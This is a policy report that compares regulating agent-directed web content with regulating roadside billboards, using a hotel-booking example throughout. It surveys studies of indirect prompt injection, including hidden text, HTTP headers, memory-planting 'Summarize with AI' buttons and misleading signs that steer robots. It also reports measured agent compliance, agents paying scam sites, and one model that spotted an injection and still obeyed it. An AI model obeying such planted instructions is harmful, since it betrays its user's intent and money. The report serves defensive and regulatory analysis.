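# Governing web content that captures the attention of AI agents: lessons from roadside signs

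## Why compare web content for AI agents with roadside billboards

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by reading content and taking actions such as clicking, buying or sending messages. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. Other software lets the model open web pages, read email and use the user's accounts. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom now write with agents in mind. Agent-directed content is text, images or page elements placed where an AI agent will encounter them and meant to affect what it does. It ranges from ordinary advertising to fraud.

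Roadside billboards pose a similar problem. A driver is on the road for her own purposes, and an advertiser who has no part in them puts up a sign because she will pass it. If she looks at it too long, someone may get hurt, possibly someone who never saw the sign. Legislatures have regulated such signs for decades, courts have ruled on how far the rules may go, and traffic researchers have tried to measure the danger. Experience with AI agents is much shorter, which is a reason to look to billboards for lessons, though the comparison works much better for some parts of the problem than for others.

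### One booking, four kinds of content

Agents already book hotels. *Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) reported in September that Booking.com's agent can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. A month earlier, Google had begun limited testing of hotel booking by agents for US users, according to *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026).

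Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a double room in Paris for two nights, at under €150 a night. The agent opens a booking site and reads the page. It then picks an action, such as a search or a click, reads the resulting page, and repeats these steps until it has a room. Most of what it reads is plain information, such as prices, dates and cancellation terms, which the agent needs and nobody has reason to object to.

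AI agents also encounter advertisements. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel site with a banner and sponsored listings and gave agents ten holiday requests, ten times each. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o clicked the banner 59 times in 100 runs and completed 56 bookings through it. But when the request was for something cheap, agents on all three companies' models chose the same €139 hotel in 90 to 100 percent of runs, whatever form the banner took. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the exact figures matter little now, but it is still useful to know that the advertisement mattered most when the user's request left the choice open.

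Further on, a large green button marked "Continue" also adds travel insurance, while the link that declines the insurance sits below it in small grey type. This is a deceptive interface, or dark pattern, which is a page design that steers visitors into choices they did not want. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of computer attacks and defences, already has an entry for a hostile version. It is called *AI Agent Clickbait* and covers web content that baits agents into clicking buttons, copying code or opening particular pages.

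Last, one hotel's page has a line of white text on a white background telling any visiting AI assistant that its user has already approved this hotel and wants it booked at once. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, meaning an instruction placed in content that an agent reads and may obey as if it came from its user.

An agent is distracted when irrelevant content draws it away from the user's task, whether or not anyone intended that effect. For example, an agent that follows a spa offer and loses track of the user's €150 limit is distracted even if the spa was advertising only to people.

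### Why a page can pass for an order

A human assistant booking the same room knows without thinking that the hotel wrote the page and the boss wrote the instructions, but a language model has to work this out from text. The agent's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier reasoning into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Labels in the sequence mark the source of each part. Text labeled as the user's is supposed to carry authority. A web page is labeled as a tool's output, and the model is supposed to use it as information without following any instructions it contains.

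Telephone networks once had a similar problem. They carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a 1980s standard fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had the same kind of flaw, which programmers learned to fix reliably by writing queries so that the database treats whatever a visitor types as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix because they don't separate instructions from data internally. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy",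 meaning one that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

Labels that mark who is speaking influence models less than their designers hoped. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which speaker it attributes a text to. They trained them on identical passages under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then tested text written in a user's style but labelled as a tool's output. If the label determined the attribution, the classifiers should have given "user" a probability near zero. In three models they gave it between 79 and 88 percent, so the text's style had outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

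Agents do not always obey what they read. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a web page carried a bare fake command to upload a secret file, and most of the models complied in 0 to 2 percent of trials. A more elaborate injection raised that to between 56 and 70 percent. The compliance rate, which is the share of trials in which an agent follows the instructions in the placed content, varies widely with the wording, the model and the task.

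How much of the weakness engineers can remove is in dispute. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, points out that a drive-through worker who hears a customer order a burger and the contents of the cash drawer will not hand over the cash. People stop when something feels off. Schneier and Raghavan think general protection is impossible with today's models, but they treat the models' failure to pause in this way as an engineering deficiency and say nobody knows how much of the rest is inherent. If agent makers could fix the problem at reasonable cost, there would be less reason to restrict what others may put on the web and more reason to make agent makers pay.

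### The parties, and where the comparison strains

| On the road | On the web | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | AI agent | The program looking for a room |
| Road | The web, including email | The booking site and the hotels' pages |
| Sign owner | Placer: whoever writes agent-directed content and puts it where agents will read it | A hotel, a rival, a fraudster |
| Land owner | Host: the site, platform or advertising network on which someone else's content appears | The booking site |
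| Car maker | Agent maker: the company that develops the agent or the model inside it | The AI company |
| Injured third party | Whoever bears the loss without having chosen the risk | A friend whose details sat in the traveller's mailbox |

The table omits the user and the deployer because they have no counterparts in an ordinary billboard dispute. The user resembles a passenger who has told a taxi driver where to go. The deployer, the business that puts an agent to work and gives it access to accounts and tools, resembles the taxi firm. The user is often also the one harmed, and is then more like a passenger with a complaint against the firm than a pedestrian who has been hit.

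A website host is only loosely comparable to a landowner. A farmer who leases a strip of field to a billboard company knows the billboard is there, but a booking site knows much less about what its guests write in reviews. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tests whether planted instructions divert agents from their tasks, used copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services because ordinary users can edit so much of what appears on them. A host can also turn agents away, while a farmer can't turn away traffic on a public highway. Stoltz (2026), in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, reported in November that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

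The larger problem with the comparison is that a billboard can only distract drivers, who know that advertisers have no authority to direct them, whereas a hidden instruction can work even on an agent that is attending closely to the page. Designs that catch a driver's eye may also be less useful on agents. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) argues that banners and pop-ups lose effectiveness when agents read a page's underlying code. Results from the mock hotel site were mixed. When Stöckl and Nitu replaced the text banner with a picture, clicks by the agent using Anthropic's model fell from 59 to 27, while clicks by the agent using Google's model rose from 29 to 47.

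Drivers, neighbours, police and the county inspector can all see a billboard, but people may not see everything a web page presents to an agent. According to Google's developer guide *Build agent-friendly websites*, by Kulikowski and More, agents may take in a page as a screenshot, as raw code or as the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. The code and the accessibility tree can contain text that never appears on a person's screen. A server can also send agents a different page. *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes sites that detect a visiting agent and give it a page that looks the same but carries hidden instructions. The paper adds that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would make this easier.

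A website can serve separate pages to AI agents without any trickery. In August, API Evangelist (2026), a blog about the interfaces programs use to access the web, found that the magazine Time was sending agents a plain-text version of its articles while people got the normal page. On roughly a quarter of pages, the agents' version included a block from an advertiser, which appeared before the article and made up 41 to 70 percent of the text. This is about as close as the web comes to a billboard for agents, and a person visiting the same address would not know it was there.

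### Signs that steer machines

AI systems that control robots and vehicles can encounter actual roadside signs. Engineers have begun using vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to steer drones and cars. A system that reads street signs will also read any other sign in view. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put written signs in front of such systems and measured how often the systems followed the signs' instructions.

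In a flight simulator, a drone choosing between a clear roof and one covered in debris always chose the clear one. When researchers put a sign on the other roof declaring it safe, the drone landed in the debris in 92 percent of runs. On street photographs not used to design the signs, a driving system running on GPT-4o gave the command the sign was meant to produce about 82 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent without a sign. The researchers also tested a small robot car, which UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes as driving itself around the halls of a university building. The car should have stopped for an obstacle, but GPT-4o ordered it to drive on in 4 percent of trials without a sign and about 90 percent with one. Signs had less effect on InternVL, an openly available model, raising the rate from 17 percent without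 a sign to 54 or 42 percent with one, depending on where the sign stood.

In one robot-car trial, the model identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision in its written reasoning, but took the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. This differs from billboard distraction, in which a driver fails to notice the car ahead.

These results have limits. Both models were old, general-purpose models that were not specially trained for driving. Burbano and colleagues also assumed that the sign-writer knew the vehicle's task and its model's standing instructions. Cruder signs sometimes failed. In one case, someone held up a placard urging the car onward, but the system still stopped for pedestrians. People could also read the signs, so concealment was a smaller problem than on the web, although versions in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

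### Agent traps and the accountability gap

A sign of that kind is more like a forged traffic sign than a billboard. Franklin and colleagues make a similar comparison when they liken protecting agents to making sure that driverless cars can recognise and reject tampered road signs. The comparison fits the white-on-white instruction in the hotel example but not the banner, so anyone who models a rule on roadside signs has to decide which of the two the rule is for.

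They use "traps" to mean content built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and sort traps into six categories by target: what the agent perceives, how it reasons, what it remembers and learns, what it does, how groups of agents behave, and the person supervising. They consider the last two categories more theoretical than the better-studied attacks on perception and action.

They propose that the law separate active traps from passive content that an agent misunderstands because of its own limits. The distinction makes sense in extreme cases, but it helps little with text that an advertiser writes to influence agents without taking control of them.

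Franklin and colleagues also name an "accountability gap". If a compromised agent commits a financial crime, nobody yet knows how the law would divide liability between the agent's operator (the deployer, in this report's terms), the model provider (the agent maker) and the owner of the web domain (the host). The list includes the placer only if the placer owns the site, so it leaves out a stranger who writes a poisoned review on someone else's site. That stranger is the most obvious culprit and may be the hardest to find, since they also warn that an agent's bad output is difficult to trace back to the content that caused it.

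Suppose the traveller's agent obeys a line in a guest review, books a non-refundable suite and sends the card details to a stranger. Who should pay for the loss: the writer of the line, the site that showed it, the company that made the agent, the business that ran it, or the traveller? The law already limits where and how people place signs beside a road. May it also act before any money is lost, by limiting where and how people place content that agents will read, even though much of that content is advertising or opinion that its authors are otherwise free to publish?

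## Instructions hidden in web pages: how they reach agents and how common they are

The white-on-white line on the hotel's page can affect the traveller's booking only if it reaches the model inside the agent, and many planted instructions never do. Whether one reaches the model depends on where it is in the page and how the agent's software prepares the page for the model.

### From the page to the model

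A placer can put an instruction in several parts of a server's response to an agent. The response begins with HTTP headers, which browsers read but do not display. These short lines give details such as the type and length of the file. The page's code comes next. Besides the text that people see, the code can contain comments that programmers leave for each other, metadata such as the description that appears when someone shares a link, and structured data that summarises the page for search engines. It can also contain sentences that nobody can see because the styling rules shrink them to nothing, colour them to match the background or push them off the screen.

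A web page's raw code is long, so the agent's software often converts the page before the model reads it. Each kind of conversion removes some of the places where instructions can be hidden but keeps others.

| What the model receives | Instruction in a header | Instruction in a comment or metadata | Instruction in text hidden by styling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text without the code | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept, and looks like any other sentence |
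| The page's code | Lost | Kept | Kept, often with signs of the hiding |
| The server's whole reply | Kept | Kept | Kept, often with signs of the hiding |
| An outline of the displayed page | Lost | Mostly lost | Depends on the method of hiding |
| A screenshot | Lost | Lost | Lost |

In the hotel example, the hidden line is dangerous when the agent reads the page as plain text. The converter removes the styling that hid the line, along with the rest of the code, so the agent reads it as another sentence between the room description and the price.

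Instructions hidden in HTTP headers can reach an agent because some of the tools that agents use to fetch pages pass headers on, although most conversions drop them. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, describes October tests of three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model received the test headers even during an everyday job such as checking that a site was online. By default the models did not act on the headers, but when the user's own request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs.

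An instruction that reaches the model works only if the model treats it as a command, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that this depends more on the instruction's style than on its label. The agent also needs the means to carry it out. An agent that can only read pages cannot delete files, and it cannot pay for anything without a payment tool. The traveller's agent is exposed because it has a card number and permission to book.

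### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted planted instructions on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. This sample contained 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million sites. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, and two reviewers removed them. The researchers then ran similar searches on Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 confirmed instructions on 11,722 pages at 2,042 sites.

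Only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common the practice is, because the researchers queried the other two sources specifically for suspicious phrases. In Common Crawl they found instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on 285 sites, or about one in 87,000. These ratios make it hard to justify Khodayari and colleagues' description of the practice as widespread, since an agent that opened pages at random would almost never encounter such an instruction. The true number is higher because a phrase search misses unusual wording, other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login and any version of a page that a site serves only to AI agents.

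Most of the instructions are copies. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 percent of cases. The most common, with 3,504 instances, directs the model to drop its task and return random numbers. Another, an order to repeat a fixed string endlessly, appears on 1,018 sites, half of those in the collection. A header named X-LLM appears on 1,017 sites. Because the two counts are so close, a single operator or piece of software probably added both. If so, the 2,042 sites in the collection reflect far fewer separate decisions to address AI systems.

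About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, with just over half in headers alone. Another 4,608 were in parts that browsers can display. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 236 of these instructions were visible to people and 2,703 were hidden. Most of the rest had disappeared. Some of the concealment may be accidental. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, and many careless designs fail that test. A rule against concealment would have to account for the difference between accidental and deliberate hiding.

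Site operators had placed 78.4 percent of the instructions. Another 20.1 percent were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and product listings, and 1.4 percent were in comments and similar posts by users. So in most cases, whoever placed the instructions owns the site and is easy to find. Instructions planted by users, for example in reviews, make up a larger share when counted by site. In Common Crawl, users had planted them on 81 of the 285 affected sites, or 28 percent.

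The instructions also tend to stay up. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection then. The 10,000 most popular sites carried injections less often than other sites. Rates were higher in categories such as job listings and shopping, and lower in banking and air travel.

### What the placers want

The reviewers sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction could have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

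| Aim | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect data | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal details or train on the text |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | Include a given phrase in the reply |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Recommend a product, cite a page or praise a job candidate |
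| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Between 27 and 47 percent of all the instructions served at least one of two defensive aims, data protection and bot detection. The exact share depends on how much the two groups overlap. An employer can add a line to a job advertisement asking any AI that writes an application to open with a set phrase, which exposes applicants who let an agent apply for them. Other sites use honeypots, which are instructions to contact an outside address, to identify the agents that obey them.

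Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but its main targets are the same crawlers and scrapers that the defensive instructions address. One text in the collection contains both a demand for random numbers and terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. Much of the disruption is probably site owners retaliating against companies that copy their pages. If so, self-defence is a more common motive than the table suggests.

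Only 13 instructions, on 10 sites, were written to steal data. Nine were meant to extract a model's standing instructions, and four to extract secrets such as access keys. The small number is only partly reassuring, because the main targets were customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records and internal systems.

Of the instructions found, 99 percent were meant to replace the agent's task entirely. The method partly explains this figure, because the search was for phrases that cancel earlier instructions. It would have missed advertisements and other persuasive text without instructions.

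### How often models complied, and why page structure matters

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They picked 100 different instructions at random, gave 13 models the pages containing them, each in four forms, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent.

| Form of the page | Compliance rate | Trials that ended in an error |
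|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's whole reply | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the instructions most often, in 8 percent of trials on plain text. Other groups of models did so in 2.4 to 3.4 percent.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the differences to clues in the page's structure. A model that reads the code can tell when a sentence is inside a comment or styled to be invisible, and text that no visitor can read is suspicious. A plain-text version of the page keeps the sentence but removes those clues.

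The errors account for little of the gap. Some models could not take in such long inputs, so they gave no answer and could not obey the instruction. But excluding the failed trials raises the rate for page code only to about 1.4 percent, and the outline had a low rate with few failures. A more serious problem is that the instruction may not always have reached the model. An outline may omit some hidden text, and plain text loses the headers and most comments. The 3.9 percent rate therefore probably understates the danger from hidden sentences that survive conversion.

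The two closed models, one of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25.1 percent of trials, compared with 4.8 percent for small models. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

The trials were a mild test because the models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so they could not show whether following hidden instructions in a summary would have led to an unwanted purchase. The trials did show that agent makers can lower the risk by changing how they present pages to the model, and Khodayari and colleagues place the ultimate responsibility with those makers.

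### Other counts

Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google describe a similar search in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). They matched phrases in Common Crawl, had a Gemini model judge the intent of each passage and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, some promotion, some attempts to keep agents away and a small number of mostly crude attempts at theft or destruction. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Another instructed AI systems to include useful context in their summaries, which the researchers considered benign.

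The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or a few thousand. Each edition of Common Crawl also covers a different set of pages, which may explain part of the change.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Kaleli, Farooqi and colleagues at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring data. Requests for irrelevant output were the largest group of cases at 28.6 percent, but 14.2 percent were attempts to make an agent destroy data and 6.2 percent were attempts to obtain unauthorised payments. One page tried to make agents send $5,000 to the attacker. Another, which advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount, contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that check advertisements for fraud. Unit 42 knows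 of no confirmed case of such an attack getting past a working ad checker.

Plainly visible text was the most common way of delivering an instruction in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 percent, while Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any instructions delivered that way. The two groups looked in different places. Half of Khodayari and colleagues' cases were in headers, which, as Andrews points out, don't appear among Unit 42's delivery methods. A security company's monitoring is also likely to pick up more fraud than a general archive does. Unit 42 published percentages but not the number of pages behind them, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common these instructions are.

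Unit 42 opened its article with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the attack examples in it. A rule against giving orders to agents would also prohibit this notice, unless the rule took account of purpose.

Most of the agent-directed headers that Andrews found were harmless. She searched 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, for headers written for AI systems and found them on 7,959 sites. On 7,271 of those sites, the header only pointed to another resource, usually llms.txt, a file that describes the site to language models. Thirty sites, about one in 265, attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. A companion scan by Signals Corps found injection attempts in the llms.txt files of two sites out of 113,457. Khodayari and colleagues found headers with injections on over 1,600 sites, but most of those must have come from Censys and Shodan,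 since Common Crawl gave them only 285 affected sites.

Andrews found that a filter for this content would have wrongly flagged 910 sites if it judged headers by their names alone. Andrews also found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. If such a site serves agents a separate page, an archive that visits under a single identity will record only one of the versions.

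### Scams that bring the agent to the page

The hotel's hidden line reaches only agents that would have visited the page anyway. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two frauds whose operators packed their pages with search terms so that the pages would appear near the top of the results when agents searched for help.

The first site posed as documentation for Python software. Its creator used structured data and off-screen text to tell agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and supplied a payment link. The creator also asked human visitors to pay. Zscaler, a security company, traced the site to someone with ten code repositories that led to similar sites. One of those sites, a fake running blog meant to make agents buy shoes, is also on Unit 42's list, so the two companies' findings overlap.

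The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained no request for payment. Its hidden text instructed language models to treat the fake address as the official one and rank it first.

Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, told it to work independently and ran it on 26 models. On the first site, four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site, GPT-5.4 when it saw the site alongside other sources but not the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the site alone. No model was fooled when it could compare the fake with the real site. A spending limit and a second source would therefore have prevented much of the trouble.

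There is no evidence that an agent outside the laboratory paid. The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site demanded, and Zscaler thinks the money may have come from earlier attacks.

These frauds fit the billboard comparison badly. An advertiser rents a spot that drivers already pass, so a legislature can respond by limiting where signs may stand. Someone who manipulates search results draws traffic to the page, and limits on location do little to prevent that. The search engine can do more, because it can rank the page lower.

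### Companies that want assistants to favour them

Legitimate businesses plant instructions too. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different instructions from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The instructions were embedded in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools generate these buttons, so companies don't need any skill to make them. The tools' makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", where SEO (search engine optimization) means getting pages to rank well in searches.

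The text reaches the model as the user's own message, with the user's full authority, so strictly speaking this isn't indirect prompt injection. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish its user from a web page would have reason to obey it. If the assistant stores the instruction in its memory, the effect can also outlast the visit. A click on a hotel chain's blog in March may influence the choice of a room in June, after the traveller has forgotten the blog. The closest roadside equivalent would be a sign that rewrote the saved destinations in a car's navigation system.

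Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It says that results varied among assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The finding still matters for regulation, because when a company with a name and an address places the instructions, a regulator can find it. Fraudsters are harder to reach, and most of the pranksters in the other counts are hardly worth pursuing.

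### Results for newer agents

Khodayari and colleagues tested crude instructions on models that were mostly small or old. AI companies test their strongest agents against much better attacks, and the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at an attack failed. When the model operated a graphical screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the model evidently resisted the attack in some test cases however many times the attacker tried.

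Later models resist hidden instructions much better. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent, which Andrews cites, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, which gives the attacker 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. The rate was 2.6 percent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described in June as the best result so far, and 2.8 percent for Fable 5.

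Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. They are not a random sample of future attacks. Anthropic has described testing its browser agent with an automated attacker that combines techniques already known to work, which leaves out undiscovered ones. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

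Company tests use strong attacks on strong models, while Khodayari and colleagues tested relatively weak attacks on relatively weak models. Neither measures how often today's best agents obey the instructions actually found on the web, though that rate is presumably lower than both measured rates. How much harm a low rate would cause depends on how many pages agents read and how much damage each mistake does.

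The percentages above do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Anthropic ran separate injection tests on the model behind Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) covers them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety report. Gemini 4 was tested in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. An attack counts as successful if it does something serious, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, calls *FrontierBreach* the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a version of Google's model. As the Opus 4.6 results showed, a perfect score in one setting is a poor guide to performance in another, and a long office task gives an agent many more documents to read, and more tools to misuse, than a single visit to a booking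 site.

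## Content that distracts or persuades agents without giving orders

An agent that never obeyed a planted instruction could still book the wrong room, because content can influence it without giving orders. The banner on the hotel site and the green button that adds travel insurance are examples. Such content is the closest match to a billboard, and agents meet it far more often than planted instructions, which Khodayari and colleagues found on very few of the pages they searched. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review in which the US Federal Trade Commission and its counterparts abroad found at least one possible deceptive interface on nearly 76 percent of the websites and apps they examined. The two surveys sampled different things, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

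### Scoring a single click

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines distraction without assuming that anyone means to mislead the agent. At each step, the agent has a goal and sees a screen. The paper divides the screen's content into content that is useful or necessary for the goal and distracting content, which is irrelevant to the goal and may suggest a different one. An action is correct if it serves the goal, distracted if it follows the distracting content, and invalid if the screen does not allow it. The distraction rate is the number of distracted actions divided by the number of screens tested.

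Suppose the traveller's agent has searched for Paris hotels under €150 when a box covers the results and offers a spa weekend. The box has a button marked "See offer", a "No thanks" link and a cross in the corner. The offer is distracting content. The results underneath are useful, and so are the link and the cross, because the agent has to close the box to go on. Clicking the link or the cross is a correct action, clicking "See offer" is a distracted one, and trying to click a hotel behind the box is an invalid one, because the box blocks the click.

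Ma and colleagues used the home page of a web shop to make 662 screens with pop-ups. They also made 536 screens with distractions in search results, product recommendations and chat windows. They asked ten models to choose the next action. GPT-4o followed the pop-up on 6.5 percent of screens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 11.9 percent and the Chinese model GLM-4V on 59.1 percent.

The researchers then made the screens easier to read by giving the models a list of the available actions. GPT-4o's invalid actions almost disappeared, but its distraction rate rose from 6.5 to 26 percent and its correct actions fell from 87 to 73 percent. Claude's distraction rate rose from 11.9 to 21.7 percent.

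These models are long out of date, so the scoring method is now more useful than the scores. The test also covered only one action at a time. An agent that opens the spa offer may close it again and book the right room, which would leave the traveller no worse off.

### Distraction, deception and persuasion

Ma and colleagues' definition depends on relevance, so it misses two other ways that content can affect an agent. First, content can mislead an agent with false information. The researchers scored a click on an invented product in a list of recommendations as distracted, although the agent may well have been trying to do its task. Second, content can influence the choices an agent makes within its task. If a banner advertises a €140 hotel in Paris and the agent books it, every click counts as correct, even if the agent would otherwise have chosen another hotel.

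| Effect | How the content works | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Irrelevant content draws the agent off the user's task | The agent follows the spa offer and loses track of the €150 limit |
| Deception | A falsehood, a concealed fact or a misleading design produces a choice the user did not want | The agent clicks "Continue" and buys insurance |
| Persuasion | True and relevant content tips a choice that the user left open | The agent picks a hotel because its listing truthfully mentions quiet rooms |

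The law has reasons to treat distraction, deception and honest persuasion differently. Regulators can restrict distracting content without judging its message, much as they limit the size of signs. To restrict deception, they have to judge whether the content misleads, as consumer-protection law already requires when the audience is human. Honest persuasion is a normal part of commerce and may leave the user better off.

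In practice the lines are harder to draw. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) separates deceptive interfaces from advertising on the grounds that deceptive interfaces are manipulative, intentional and part of the page's own design, while law and convention bar advertisers from deceiving. Requiring intent is awkward when the visitor is an agent, because a careless layout that no person would misread may still mislead a machine. The same "Overall Pick" badge can also be honest persuasion if the shop awards it on merit or deception if the shop sells it to the highest bidder.

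### Two experiments that disagree about agents

Cuvin and colleagues built 600 tasks on artificial websites and collected 100 from real ones. A typical task is to buy a bouquet of flowers for under $30 on a page where premium shipping is already ticked. The agent could always avoid the trap and still finish the task. The tasks were easy without the traps: when the researchers removed them from the artificial pages, agents succeeded in 98.7 to 100 percent of attempts. With the traps in place, agents fell for them in 60 to 79 percent of attempts. The rate for GPT-5, the newest model tested, was 71 percent. The 200 people who tried the tasks without knowing about the traps fell for 31 percent of them.

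A second experiment, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), used several of the same models and reached a very different result. It used a browser extension to insert deceptive elements into live websites as someone used them, and set 313 tasks on 55 sites such as Booking.com and Starbucks. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5 percent of the traps, and the five agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 percent. A statistical test detected no overall difference between people and agents. The insertions were convincing enough that 25 of the 29 participants thought the sites themselves had put them there.

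The table gives the share of traps that worked. The categories in the two studies only roughly correspond.

| Type of trap | Agents, Cuvin and colleagues | People | Agents, Guo and colleagues | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 60–79% | 31% | 32–38% | 33% |
| Claims that a product is popular | 60–94% | 18% | 6–7% | 9% |
| Demands for an unneeded step, such as installing an app | 46–72% | 34% | 8–17% | 8% |
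| Extras added or ticked in advance | 50–86% | 55% | 63–87% | 56% |

People did about equally well in both studies, but GPT-5 fell for 71 percent of the traps in one and 32 percent in the other. The row on popularity suggests a reason beyond the differences in agent software and in the mix of traps. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the claim of popularity appears above a button that starts a free trial. The user never asked for a trial, so the agent can decline. Cuvin and colleagues describe notices such as the number of people viewing an item, which are relevant to choosing a product. If the two sets of tasks differ this way throughout, the results match Stöckl and Nitu's finding that advertising on their hotel site mattered most when the request left the choice open.

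In nearly every test across the studies, extras ticked in advance caught both people and agents more than half the time. Hidden information was even more effective in *SusBench*, where people avoided it 18 percent of the time and agents 8 to 15 percent. However, the test used a strict measure, counting any person or agent that never opened a line such as "See extra fee" as caught. Guo and colleagues conclude that regulators should concentrate on covert designs like these, because people and agents mostly resist guilt-inducing wording and oversized buttons.

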